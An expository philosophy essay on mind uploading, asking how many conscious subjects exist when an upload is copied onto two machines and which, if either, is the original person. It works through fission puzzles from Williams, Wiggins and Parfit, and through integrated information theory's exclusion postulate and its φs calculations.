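# Counting subjects at a moment and tracing persons through time when an uploaded mind is copied

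## Two questions: how many subjects there are, and which of them was you

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer. A scanner would record the brain's neurons and their connections, and a program built from that record would work as the brain did. The idea raises the old philosophical problem of personal identity, which is to explain what makes someone who exists later the very same individual as someone who existed earlier.

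Suppose a woman goes to a clinic where the staff freeze her brain, slice it layer by layer and record what they find, which destroys the brain. They load the record into two identical machines, one on the left of the room and one on the right, and start both. Each machine now runs an upload, a working emulation of her brain. Both uploads remember the taxi to the clinic and the form she signed there, and both answer to her name. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that many people expect this kind of destructive slicing to be the first form of uploading that works.

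Chalmers splits the worry about surviving such a procedure into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be me. Some theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, in which case neither upload is conscious. But if we assume that both uploads have experiences, we can still ask how many conscious subjects are in the room and which of them, if any, is the woman who took the taxi.

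The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry calls these the population question and the persistence question. It compares them to asking how many characters are on stage at a given moment in a play, and which characters from the opening have lasted to the end. Philosophers also speak of "synchronic" and "diachronic" identity, but the entry warns that these labels suggest two kinds of identity. There is only one relation of identity, though we can count things at a single moment or over a stretch of time. It is safer to use "synchronic count" for the number of subjects that exist at one moment, and to keep "diachronic identity" for the case where someone at one time and someone at another are one and the same.

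Counting subjects is harder than it looks, even without computers. Some philosophers argue that cutting the main connections between the two halves of a brain leaves two people in one body. In *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams (1973) discussed a patient known as Miss Beauchamp, who seemed to have several personalities. He observed that someone holding a piece at each end of a tangled skein of wool can ask whether this thread is the same as that one, or whether the two pieces belong to one thread. He preferred the second form when the number of threads is in doubt. In the clinic, the number may be the easier question, since a visitor could be sure that there are two subjects in the room and have no idea whether the woman is still alive.

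### Identity and exact similarity

"The same" can mean qualitatively identical, which is being exactly alike, or numerically identical, which is being one thing rather than two. The uploads are clearly qualitatively identical when they start. Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with billiard balls in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is still the same ball. People mix the two meanings when they say that someone is "not the same person" since an accident, because they mean that numerically the same person has changed. Parfit's own example was that he might be a different person in character after marrying, but this would not mean that he had died.

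Exact similarity therefore cannot show that either upload is the woman. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious state. Chalmers would survive the twin's death, but he would die if he were killed and the twin spared. This is especially easy to overlook when the similarity is in memory. Williams noted that living in the same house differs from living in exactly similar houses, but that two men have the same character if their characters are exactly similar. He thought the same was true of memories. He added that calling something a memory implies that it is correct, so we avoid prejudging the dispute by saying only that both uploads seem to remember being the woman in the taxi.

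Numerical identity obeys strict logical rules. Everything is identical with itself, which makes identity reflexive. And if x is identical with y, then whatever is true of x is true of y, a principle known as Leibniz's Law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry points out that two more properties follow from this pair:

- Identity is symmetric: if x = y, then y = x. It is true of x that it is identical with x, so if x = y, the same must be true of y.
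- Identity is transitive: if x = y and y = z, then x = z. It is true of y that x is identical with it, so if y = z, the same must be true of z.

Leibniz's Law allows a white ball to become red, provided we keep track of tense. David Wiggins (1967) made this point in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* with the example of John Doe, a supposed dunce at school who grows up to be Sir John Doe, Lord Mayor of London. The Lord Mayor is not a boy and the boy holds no office, yet they are the same human being. The Lord Mayor was once a boy, and the boy was going to be Lord Mayor, so their properties do not conflict.

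Identity is also one-to-one, so nothing can be identical with two different things. Other relations can be reflexive, symmetric and transitive without being one-to-one. For example, any number of people can share a birthday. Seeming to remember someone's morning is not one-to-one either, as the two machines show. Most of the difficulty about copying comes from trying to explain identity, which cannot branch, in terms of relations that can.

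### Subjects and persons

Here, a subject is whatever has an experience at a given moment. A person has a life that extends over time, with memories, plans and responsibilities. In John Locke's seventeenth-century definition, a person can consider itself as "the same thinking thing, in different times and places". A subject doesn't need to be able to do this. A creature that only ever felt one flash of warmth would be a subject for as long as the flash lasted, but it would not be a person in Locke's sense.

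The number of subjects and the number of persons also seem to differ in ordinary life. We normally suppose that a person goes on existing through dreamless sleep, although there may be no experience then and so no subject. In a harder case, from *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he sees two ways to attack the last problem, so he divides his mind, tries one with each half, then reunites them and writes out the better result. While the halves are apart, each stream of thought is unaware of the other, except that he can see his other hand writing. Afterwards he remembers both. Parfit argues that one person sat the exam throughout. If he is right, and if each stream had its own subject, then for a few minutes there were two subjects and one person.

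The example had some basis in fact. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres in patients with severe epilepsy, and the researcher R. W. Sperry described the apparent result as "two separate spheres of consciousness". Parfit later wrote, in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, that these cases drew him into philosophy.

Part of the dispute is whether a person is a subject, a series of subjects, or something else, such as a living organism. To leave that question open, we will call each upload a successor of the woman, meaning a later subject that may or may not be her.

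### The divided brain

The best-known version of the puzzle is Parfit's, which involves brain transplants instead of computers. If surgeons moved Parfit's brain into another body, and the person who woke up had his character and seemed to remember his life, most of us would agree that this person was Parfit. People have also survived with half of their brain destroyed, so it seems that Parfit could survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. If they instead transplanted both halves, each into a different body, two people would wake up who both had his character and seemed to remember his life. Philosophers use the term fission for this kind of case, in which one person is followed by two, each related to the original in the way that is normally enough for survival.

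Parfit took the operation from Wiggins, who had built on Sydney Shoemaker's story of a transplanted brain. The logical difficulty goes back at least to an essay Williams published in 1956–57. In it, a man named Charles wakes up with what appear to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, and every claim that historians can check fits Fawkes's life. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen at the same time to his brother Robert. They cannot both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be the same person. Nothing favours either brother, so it would be empty to call one Fawkes and the other merely like him. Williams concluded that both had only become like Fawkes, and that we should describe Charles in the same way even if Robert had never changed.

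That conclusion is easy to accept partly because Charles's memories have no explanation, so clairvoyance would account for them as well as anything else. Wiggins described a case where the memories can be explained. Surgeons split the brain of a man called Brown and house the halves in two bodies. The results, Brown I and Brown II, are equally intelligent and seem to remember exactly the same things. Wiggins wrote that we cannot dismiss these apparent memories because we understand "far too well" why they have them. Each has part of the brain Brown had when the remembered events happened.

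As with Brown I and Brown II, a clear causal path runs from the woman's morning to what each of her uploads seems to remember. The uploads are also better matched than real hemispheres, which differ in ability, so Wiggins had to stipulate that his two were equal. But the upload case is weaker in that neither upload carries any of her living brain, while Brown's successors each carry part of his. Anyone who thinks that a person goes where the brain goes will say that she died on the slicing table and that starting a second machine made no difference. The divided brain is also difficult for that view, since Brown's successors have equal shares of his brain.

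### Deriving the contradiction

Let W be the woman, L the successor in the left-hand machine and R the successor in the right-hand one. Suppose that some relation, whether psychological continuity or anything else, is enough to make a later subject the same individual as an earlier one, and that both successors stand in that relation to her. Then:

1. W = L, because L stands in the relation to her.
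2. W = R, because R stands in it too.
3. L = W, from line 1, because identity is symmetric.
4. L = R, from lines 3 and 2, because identity is transitive.
5. L ≠ R, because things are true of one that are not true of the other. L is on the left of the room, and from the first second each has experiences that the other lacks.

Lines 4 and 5 cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same result by counting the people in the whole story. If the woman is the same person as each successor, the story contains only one person. But there are two successors, so it contains at least two people.

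Any relation that could hold between one earlier person and two later ones will produce the same contradiction if we treat it as enough for identity, whatever the details of the brains or machines involved. Parfit restates Williams's lesson as the claim that psychological continuity cannot be the criterion of identity, because identity is logically one-to-one and psychological continuity is not.

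The question of which successor is the woman has four possible answers: neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both.

The answer "neither" avoids contradiction, but it is hard to believe for anyone who thinks she would have survived as a single upload. Starting a second machine across the room does not seem enough to kill her. Parfit asked of his own case, "How could a double success be a failure?" She would survive if the answer were "left only" or "right only", but nothing could make one of these true rather than the other. The staff used one record and identical machines, so any reason for choosing the left successor is an equally good reason for choosing the right.

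The answer "both" conflicts with line 4 unless the two successors are in fact one person. Parfit seriously considers whether his operation leaves one person with two bodies and a divided mind, as in the exam. He rejects this view because the exam involved only one body and the mind soon reunited, and neither is true of the operation. Its two products could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. Philosophers have proposed ways to defend "neither" and "both", but each defence has drawbacks.

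All four answers imply a synchronic count of two subjects having experiences in the clinic on Tuesday evening, but they differ on everything the woman wanted to know.

### A theory that counts

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is a theory of consciousness that could supply that count. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, in *Integrated information theory* (2026), describe it as unusual because its proponents start from features they take every experience to have, then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have them. *System Integrated Information* (2022) lists five such features, in addition to the fact that experience exists. One is that an experience is definite, meaning that it is this whole, with no more and no less in it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the physical counterpart, called the exclusion postulate,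 which requires the substrate of a consciousness to be a definite set of units, "neither less nor more". This postulate rules out overlapping subjects and, together with a measure of how far a system's parts work as one, yields a number of subjects for any given system. The calculation uses the system's state and causal mechanisms at the current moment. Barrett and colleagues add that the exact patches of matter that qualify as conscious will typically change all the time. Repeating the calculation a second later gives the subjects that exist then, but does not match any of them with a subject from the second before.

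A defender of IIT could fairly say that a theory that counts subjects does not also need a theory of persistence, because a theory of consciousness only has to explain what experience is and where it occurs. That may not satisfy the woman. If the left-hand upload is going to be in pain tomorrow, she would like to know today whether the pain will be hers, and she can't work that out from knowing that there will be two subjects. But there may be nothing further to know. Parfit thought that in cases of division the question of identity need have no answer, any more than the question whether England was the same nation after 1066, and that identity was not what she should care about anyway. If he is right, a count of subjects could be complete. If there is always a fact about which later subject she is, IIT leaves it out, and either an addition to the theory or some other account of survival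 has to provide it.

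## How the exclusion postulate counts subjects at a moment

When two sets of units overlap, the exclusion postulate allows only the one that acts more strongly on itself as a whole to be a subject. The postulate rests on the claim that experience is definite. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *IIT Wiki*, give the example of someone typing who sees the whole visual field but nothing behind their head, and feels the keys but not the oxygen level of their blood. The experience has a border, and IIT's proponents infer that the units responsible for it must have a border too.

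Finding that border requires knowing the current state of a substrate, meaning a set of units that someone could observe and manipulate. The units could be neurons or circuit elements, but in the published examples they are usually simple on/off switches.

### From a set of units to φs

The first step is to write down how the units affect one another. In principle, an experimenter would set the units to each possible combination of on and off, and record how likely every combination is to follow it in a table called the transition probability matrix. Three switches have eight combinations, so their matrix has eight rows and eight columns. The matrix includes combinations that the units may never reach by themselves, because in IIT what the units could do matters as well as what they are doing.

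The next step is to choose a candidate set of units and hold everything outside it fixed in its current state. The outside units still affect how much power the set has over itself. Hendren and colleagues describe a unit B that receives a signal from a unit I. When I is off, B has an 80% chance of staying as it is. When I is on, B will almost certainly be on at the next time step whatever its current state, so B has much less power over itself.

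The candidate set's present state makes some next states likelier than others. Each possible next state gets a score, which IIT calls intrinsic information:

p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of that next state given the present one, and q is its average probability over all the states the set could be in now. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. Multiplying by p lowers the score of a set whose influence is spread over many outcomes. The next state with the highest score is the set's effect state, and a similar formula applied backwards gives its cause state.

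*System Integrated Information* includes an example with four deterministic units. Their next state is certain, so p is 1, and the chance level is 1 in 16, which gives a score of log₂(16), or 4. If one unit becomes noisy and behaves as before only 60% of the time, the score drops to 0.6 × log₂(9.6), or just under 2.

So far, nothing shows that the units form one system and not several. To test this, we divide the set into parts and replace connections between them with random noise. A cut can remove the signals going into a part, the signals coming out of it, or both. For each cut, the loss on the effect side is:

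p × log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of the effect state before the cut, and p_cut is its probability afterwards. If a cut lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss would be about 0.53. We then work out the loss for the cause state and keep the smaller loss.

System integrated information, or φs, is the loss at the minimum partition, the cut where the set is weakest. To find that cut, we divide the loss from each cut by the number of connections the cut could affect, and choose the cut with the lowest result. Comparing raw losses would be unfair because a cut through the middle of a large system affects more connections than a cut around one unit. Once the cut is chosen, φs is its original, undivided loss.

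Weak links can greatly reduce φs. In another four-unit example from the same paper, φs is 48.1% of the intrinsic information when the connections are symmetrical, but 10.0% when three units have strong links to each other and the fourth has only weak links to them. If one part of a system sends signals to the rest but receives none, φs is zero, because cutting in the other direction changes nothing.

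### Minimal and maximal existence

Two principles guide these choices. The principle of minimal existence is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". IIT therefore measures a system at its weakest point and takes the smaller of the losses on the cause and effect sides. The principle of maximal existence is that "what exists is what exists the most". IIT uses it to select the cause and effect states and to choose between overlapping sets.

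*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* illustrates the choice with three units, written aBC because the first is off and the others are on. The whole set has a φs of 0.13, the pair aB has 0.17, and a alone has 0.06. All three sets are irreducible to some degree, but aB has the highest value, so it excludes the other two. IIT calls such a set a complex. Formally, a set S is a complex if:

φs(S) > φs(S′) for every other set S′ that shares at least one unit with S

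No unit can therefore belong to two subjects. If two complexes shared a unit, each would need a higher φs than the other, which is impossible.

We then need a reason to accept the definition. The paper argues that if having the highest φs is the reason to say that a set exists as one entity, it is also the reason to deny this of any set that overlaps with it. Tononi has also appealed to simplicity, arguing that extra overlapping structures "would make no further difference". In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (2021), the philosopher James Blackmon objects that someone who finds only one experience by introspection learns what that experience contains, but not whether other experiences share their neurons. A brain could contain many overlapping subjects, each reporting "Nobody here but me!" Blackmon seems right about introspection, so the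 case for exclusion depends on the principle of maximal existence and on simplicity.

### A worked count

The eight-unit example in *System Integrated Information* shows the whole search. Units A to E form a cluster whose strongest connections run in a ring, from A to B and so on back to A. Unit F connects strongly to itself. Units G and H connect strongly to each other, but they are very noisy. Every other connection is weak.

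Eight units can form 255 sets. F alone has the highest φs, at 0.49, so it is the first complex. That eliminates every other set containing F and leaves 127 candidates. Among these, {A, B, C, D, E} has the highest φs, at 0.12, and becomes the second complex. Only G, H and the pair {G, H} remain. The pair has the highest φs of the three, at 0.06, and becomes the third complex, which leaves no units. The synchronic count for this universe is therefore three.

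Exclusion rules out sets that lie inside the five-unit complex, such as {C, D, E}, sets that contain it, such as {A, B, C, D, E, G}, and sets that partly overlap it, such as {A, B, H}. All three examples have a lower φs than the five units together. Removing any of the five units opens the ring, so some cut avoids all the strong connections. Adding F, G or H creates a new weak point.

Searching in rounds can admit a set of units that fails the formal definition above. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes that definition only as a sufficient condition. Suppose that X has a higher φs than Y, and Y has a higher φs than Z. Y overlaps with both X and Z, which share no units. X becomes the first complex and eliminates Y, so Z may qualify in a later round even though Y has a higher φs. Still, no unit belongs to two subjects, because each round removes the winner's units before the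 next begins.

### Choosing the grain

The example assumes that we already know what the units are. In a brain they could be groups of neurons, single neurons, molecules or something smaller. We would also have to decide whether a step lasts a millisecond or a minute, and whether a neuron has two states (silent or firing) or many more. IIT applies the exclusion postulate to these choices too, so the right grain is the one that gives the complex its highest φs, and all others are excluded. A brain therefore cannot contain one subject made of neurons and a second made of the molecules in those neurons.

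Giulio Tononi and Melanie Boly report in their overview *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists* that small systems can have a higher φs when several tiny units count as one larger unit, so the finest grain does not always have the highest value. The larger unit must have more integrated information than any smaller set of its components. Without that condition, a theorist could raise φs by grouping unrelated units.

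Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raised the possibility that a large region of the brain, described coarsely, could have exactly the same value as a few neurons in the visual cortex, described finely. They were writing about an earlier version of IIT, and the current version has a rule for ties. When the tied sets overlap, none of them is definite, so none qualifies, and the search moves on to other candidates. Exact ties seem unlikely in living tissue, but an engineer could build one into a symmetrical circuit, and a set with a lower value would then qualify. Tied sets that share no units can both be complexes.

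Nobody can run this search on a real brain. Each extra unit doubles the number of sets, so 300 neurons would give more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe, even before we consider cuts or grains. Claims about the brain's main complex, the one with the highest φs, therefore rest on anatomy and rough approximations. IIT's proponents expect to find it mostly towards the back of the cortex, where neurons with specialised roles form a dense lattice, rather than in the cerebellum, which has more neurons but is divided into modules.

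### Many complexes, few substantial subjects

The number of complexes depends heavily on wiring. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares five networks, each with six units in the same state:

| Wiring | Complexes | Raw count |
|---|---|---|
| One unit is a bottleneck for all the others | One pair and four single units | 5 |
| Three strong pairs with weak links between them | Three pairs | 3 |
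| A one-way ring | All six units together | 1 |
| A lattice of specialised units | All six units together | 1 |
| The same lattice, slightly altered | Four units, and the other two | 2 |

Single units count as complexes here, so under IIT they have some minimal experience. If we count this way, a human head contains an enormous number of subjects. Tononi and Boly call the tiny ones "ontological dust" and say they would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

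φs does not measure how much experience a complex has, so we need a different quantity to separate dust from anything like a human subject. In IIT, the causes and effects that each subset of the complex has within the whole, and the ways these overlap, form the cause–effect structure, which the theory identifies with the experience itself. Φ, or "big phi", is the sum of the integrated information of all the structure's components. The ring and the first lattice in the table each count as one subject, but the ring has a Φ of 7.65 and the lattice has 6,747.

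The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. In the eight-unit example, F is the main complex because it has the highest φs. But a single unit can contribute only one item to a cause–effect structure before counting overlaps, while five units can contribute up to 31.

Someone who asks how many subjects are in a room presumably wants the number of complexes with a large Φ, but IIT does not say how large is large enough. This hardly matters for people if, as IIT's proponents believe, a person's main complex has far higher Φ than the negligible ones. It could matter for a simple animal or an unusual machine, where the total number of complexes would be definite but we might not know which ones to care about.

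### What goes into the count

The calculation needs only the units' causal powers, their present state and the present state of whatever surrounds them. The units' activity alone doesn't determine the result. In one five-unit network from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the complex still contains all five units when one is switched off, but only four when that unit is disabled so that it is stuck off. The activity at that moment is the same in both cases, but the unit that was only switched off could still have switched on.

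A system's history affects the calculation only through what it has left behind in the system, such as the connections a brain forms as it learns. The cause state is the past state that best fits the formula, but the system may have reached its present state from a different one. The calculation also gives every possible state equal weight, however often the system has been in it.

The same applies to memory. Learning to recognise a face changes a brain's connections, which changes the matrix and possibly the experience. But the calculation doesn't depend on whether an apparent memory is accurate or whose life it came from. Suppose one substrate developed over forty years and a technician assembled another this morning. If they have the same matrix and present state, and equivalent surroundings, IIT assigns them the same φs and cause–effect structure.

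### Blackmon's duplicates

Blackmon bases his main objection on the role of surroundings. He calls a property intrinsic if any physical duplicate of a thing must share it. Blood type is intrinsic in this sense, but access to Wi-Fi is not. Most people would expect consciousness to be intrinsic too, but Blackmon argues that exclusion makes it more like being the most attractive person at a party, which can change when another guest arrives.

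His argument compares part of a conscious system with a duplicate of that part somewhere else. The duplicate receives the same signals from simple devices that play a fixed recording. The original part is not conscious, because it belongs to a larger complex, while the duplicate is conscious because it has no stronger rival.

In the three-unit example, unit a has a φs of 0.06 but is not a complex, because the pair aB has a φs of 0.17. A duplicate, a*, that received the same signals as a would also have a φs of 0.06. The devices sending those signals would be unaffected by a*, so no set combining them with a* would be integrated. Nothing would then exclude a*, so it would count as a subject even though a does not.

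Blackmon extends this reasoning from a single unit to people. Suppose neuroscientists connected your main complex to a larger system with a higher φs, and arranged the signals so that your neurons kept firing exactly as they would have otherwise. According to IIT, your main complex would no longer be a subject. In philosophy, a "zombie" is a physical duplicate of a conscious being that lacks consciousness. Philosophers usually claim only that zombies are conceivable, but Blackmon thinks that exclusion makes them physically possible, and probably real in simple cases.

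Blackmon would therefore drop exclusion and let subjects overlap. As evidence, he cites the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one half of a patient's brain at a time. One patient recalled that, when looking at objects with the left half asleep, "I had no words." Blackmon suggests that the half that noticed the loss had been conscious all along, inside a larger conscious brain. According to IIT, the complex instead shrinks into the waking half and later expands again. Blackmon replies that the waking half must then have either false memories or memories of another region's experience. But this assumes that whoever remembers an experience must be the same piece of brain that had it. If a person can continue while the borders of their complex move, the patient's memory may be accurate. The Wada test therefore does not decide between exclusion and overlap. Overlap also has a serious drawback.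 As Blackmon accepts, it would make the number of subjects in one brain astronomical.

In *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, Fallon and Blackmon (2021) think IIT's defenders would most likely reply that the embedded part, a, does not exist as an entity, so a* has no unconscious duplicate. But IIT also says that parts of a complex have causes and effects within it, and it is odd to say that something has causal power but does not exist. They also ask what existence would then require. If a thing must have something else to interact with, the universe as a whole does not exist, but if it only needs the ability to interact, a exists after all.

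A more modest reply seems better. Tononi and Boly distinguish things that exist for themselves from things that exist only for something else, such as an observer. A proponent of IIT can accept that a exists in the second way, since an experimenter could find and manipulate it. They can still deny that a is a separate subject, because its causal powers already contribute to the experience of aB. The two cases also differ causally, since B responds to a but the devices do not respond to a*.

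Blackmon could correctly answer that this difference lies outside a. Proponents of IIT probably have to accept that being a subject depends partly on what a system is connected to. This does not contradict the theory's claim that experience is intrinsic, because "intrinsic" in IIT means that an experience exists from its own perspective. Tononi already accepts that integrated information depends on background conditions. The result is still surprising, and it means that we cannot conclude that a brain or an upload is a subject by examining it in isolation, because connecting it to something larger could change the answer.

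## An upload copied onto two machines: what the count settles and what it leaves open

If the clinic's two machines are ordinary computers, IIT implies that neither contains more than a negligible subject. The uploads may describe the taxi ride convincingly, but there would be nobody in either machine whom the woman could have become. The fission puzzle arises only if both successors are subjects, so we have to specify the hardware before we can count subjects.

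### Why an ordinary computer falls apart

Almost all computers store their programs and data in one memory. A processor fetches a few items at a time, carries out a step and writes the result back. When such a computer emulates a brain, each "neuron" is a group of numbers that the processor updates in turn, and no physical part of the computer corresponds to a particular neuron.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked out what IIT implies about this design. They studied pairs of systems built from simple on/off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other completely enough to be functionally equivalent to it. IIT's postulates, applied to the physical units of both, implied that the two systems did not have equivalent experiences, whatever the simulated system did.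 Tononi and Boly write that the computer "disintegrates" into many small modules, each with a trivial cause–effect structure. These structures stay largely the same whatever the computer is simulating, and the result holds for computers of any size.

If that is right, a computer would experience almost the same thing whether it ran a payroll program, the woman's emulation, or ten copies of her at once.

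A decade earlier, the argument was more tentative. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that they "suspect" a computer would break down in this way, because each element in a digital circuit receives signals from and sends signals to only a few others. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also only hypothesizes that the value is low, on the grounds that a transistor's next state depends on a tiny part of the system. Tononi and Koch also considered the extreme case of a Turing machine, in which a single moving head reads and writes symbols on a very long tape. This machine can imitate any digital computer, but its causal power would lie in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time.

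Findlay and colleagues give a firmer demonstration, but it covers a basic computer simulating a simple system. They are more cautious about people, saying that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even" by simulating our neurons.

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. Chalmers accepts that some properties do not survive simulation, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being one depends only on how the parts are organised. He thinks consciousness also depends only on organisation, so the comparison with a star assumes the point in dispute.

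Chalmers imagines technicians replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change. If their consciousness disappeared suddenly, it would have to depend on one tiny component. If it faded, they would at some stage have a much poorer experience while insisting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout.

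Proponents of IIT can accept either outcome. They already think that a tiny physical change can split one subject into two, and that behaviour is a poor guide to experience. Tononi and Boly mention patients with extensive damage to the visual cortex, for whom half of visual space "ceases to exist" and who typically do not notice that anything is wrong. These patients show that people can miss a large loss, but the damage also affects what they can do. Chalmers's patient would behave perfectly normally, so the comparison only partly answers him.

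The two sides may also disagree about fewer cases than it seems. Chalmers holds that consciousness would be preserved whether the replacements were silicon circuits in the neurons' old positions or processes in a computer linked to the brain by radio. Under IIT, the circuits might preserve the person's complex if they kept the same causal connections, but the radio version would move the neurons' processing to a computer that breaks up into modules.

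### Machines that could be subjects

IIT does not require living tissue. Neuromorphic hardware has physical circuits that are laid out like a brain and do not depend on software, and Tononi and Koch see no reason why it could not one day approximate our level of consciousness. Suppose the clinic builds two such machines, each with a physical circuit for every neuron and a physical connection for every synapse, all set according to the scan.

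The wiring must include feedback. In a purely feed-forward network, signals never return to an earlier layer, so φs is zero. Tononi and Koch point out that such a network can approximate the behaviour of a network with feedback over a limited number of steps, though it generally needs many more units. An engineer could therefore build a second kind of machine that talked like the woman but contained no subject.

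Grain matters too, because each artificial neuron would contain many transistors, and φs might be highest for some small group of those. We assume that the engineers have avoided this, so that the units with the highest φs are the artificial neurons or groups of them, and that each running machine has one main complex much like the woman's. We use "substantial subject" to mean a complex whose Φ is comparable to that of a waking person's main complex. This excludes the tiny complexes that, according to IIT, exist almost everywhere.

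### Four ways to end up with two

The table shows how many substantial subjects exist at each stage of four procedures. It covers only the woman's brain and the machines, not the staff.

| Procedure | Before | During | Then | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan, two machines | 1: woman awake | 0: brain frozen, record stored | 1: left machine running | 2: both machines running |
| Non-destructive scan, one machine | 1: woman awake | 1: record stored, woman awake | 2: machine started | 2: woman and machine |
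| Upload paused and copied | 1: upload running | 0: units locked, state saved | 1: old machine restarted | 2: new machine started |
| Upload divided in half | 1: machine intact | 1: links weakened | 2: threshold passed | 2: links cut |

In the destructive scan, the count drops to zero because frozen neurons can't respond to one another. The stored record doesn't raise the count, because the cells of a storage device hold their values without influencing each other and so cannot form a large complex, however much they record about her. Starting the first machine brings the count back to one. If the staff start the second an hour later, there will be one substantial subject for that hour and two afterwards.

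A non-destructive scan leaves the woman alive. Chalmers imagines such a scan of himself producing BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends. Chalmers then asks why DigiDave should be Dave after a destructive scan if he is not Dave after a non-destructive one. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later candidate is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave does not exist. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on whether someone else exists.

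The count cannot settle that argument. With the right hardware, DigiDave's machine contains one substantial subject whether or not the old brain is alive, as long as the two are unconnected. When both exist, the total is two, but the count doesn't record which existed first.

For the paused upload, the answer depends on whether its units are merely switched off or disabled, since a switched-off unit can still belong to a complex but a disabled one cannot. Tononi and Koch therefore think a nearly silent cortex could support an experience, possibly something like the contentless awareness that some meditators seek.

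If the staff cut off the upload's cameras and microphones and let its activity die down, but left every circuit ready to respond, the count would therefore stay at one. If they instead locked each circuit in its present state, so that nothing the others did could change it, the count would fall to zero. The table covers the case where they lock the circuits to save an exact state. They could then restart the old machine and load the saved state into a new one, or scrap the old machine and load two new ones. The final count is two either way, although many people would want to know whether the original hardware was still in use.

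Dividing a machine involves no copying. It can be compared to weakening the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the brain's hemispheres. Tononi and Koch predict that if these fibres gradually became less effective, at some point a minimal further change would suddenly turn one experience into two.

We can use invented numbers to see why the change is sudden. Suppose that the intact machine has a φs of 0.40, its left half 0.30 and its right half 0.28, and that no other overlapping set does better. Engineers gradually weaken the links between the halves, which lowers the value for the whole machine. For simplicity, assume that the values for the halves do not change:

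- At 0.31, the whole machine still has the highest φs, so it is the only substantial subject.
- At 0.29, the left half has the highest φs and excludes the whole machine. The right half shares no units with the left, so it becomes the second complex in the next round of the search.

The count jumps from one to two even though the whole machine still has a higher φs than its right half. The machine never contains one and a half subjects, and the count never drops to zero, unlike in a destructive scan.

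### What the count rules out

Given suitable hardware, these counts exclude several answers that someone might otherwise give about the woman:

- She is having experiences inside the stored record. There is no substantial subject there.
- She is a single subject spread across both machines. If the machines do not interact, cutting the system between them changes nothing. The probability after the cut, p_cut, equals p, and since log₂(1) is 0, φs is zero for the pair.
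- Only one upload is conscious, so she must be that one. The machines have the same matrix and start in the same state. If their surroundings are equivalent too, either both contain a subject or neither does.
- Her brain contained two subjects all along, and the procedure merely separated them. Overlapping complexes are impossible, and before the procedure her brain had one main complex, which included both of the supposed subjects' neurons.
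- She is now the subject in an ordinary computer. A person might survive there on some other view of what persons are, but not as a substantial subject.

Conversation would not merge the uploads. When two people talk, their brains affect each other, so the pair has some integrated information, but far less than either brain has alone. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a small network, using the measure from an earlier version of IIT. Its five small complexes each score 0.19, while the larger system they form scores only 0.03, so only the five small complexes count as subjects. If engineers connected the uploads so closely that the pair had more integrated information than either machine alone, the count would fall from two to one. Tononi and Koch expect the same of two people if the link between their brains were powerful enough.

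One principle that IIT's proponents use could cast doubt on the count of two. Tononi and Boly say that if two candidate entities have all the same properties, they are one entity. IIT identifies an experience with a cause–effect structure, and the uploads' structures are exactly alike when they start. So it might seem that there is one experience with two physical bases.

A proponent can reply that the structures are alike but involve different units. Flipping a switch in the left-hand machine would alter only one structure. The published procedure also searches for sets of units, so it finds two complexes. This reply is slightly awkward for Tononi and Boly, who hold that the structure is what really exists, not the units as such. But the difficulty would soon pass, because the uploads would see the room from different places and their structures would no longer match.

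### Two histories with the same ending

These exclusions leave open which upload, if either, is the woman. Comparing two histories that end in the same way shows that the gap is not just due to missing detail.

In the copying history, the staff scan the woman on Monday and run her upload on the left-hand machine. Just before noon on Tuesday, they copy its settings and current state to the right-hand machine, which they start at noon.

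In the coincidence history, Monday is the same, but an engineer who has never heard of the woman has been assembling the right-hand machine from parts and choosing its settings at random. When the engineer starts it at noon on Tuesday, it happens to match the left-hand machine exactly. Such a match is extremely unlikely for anything the size of a brain, but it would not be surprising for a network of three switches, and IIT applies the same calculation to both.

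Let T be the transition probability matrix for everything in the room, and u its present state. These are the starting point of the analysis in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, so the number of subjects, N, depends only on them:

N = f(T, u)

At noon on Tuesday, T and u are the same in both histories. A machine's past affects the calculation only through its effects on T and u, so N must be the same too. Both histories therefore have two substantial subjects, and those subjects have the same experiences in each history. For example, the right-hand upload seems to remember the taxi in both.

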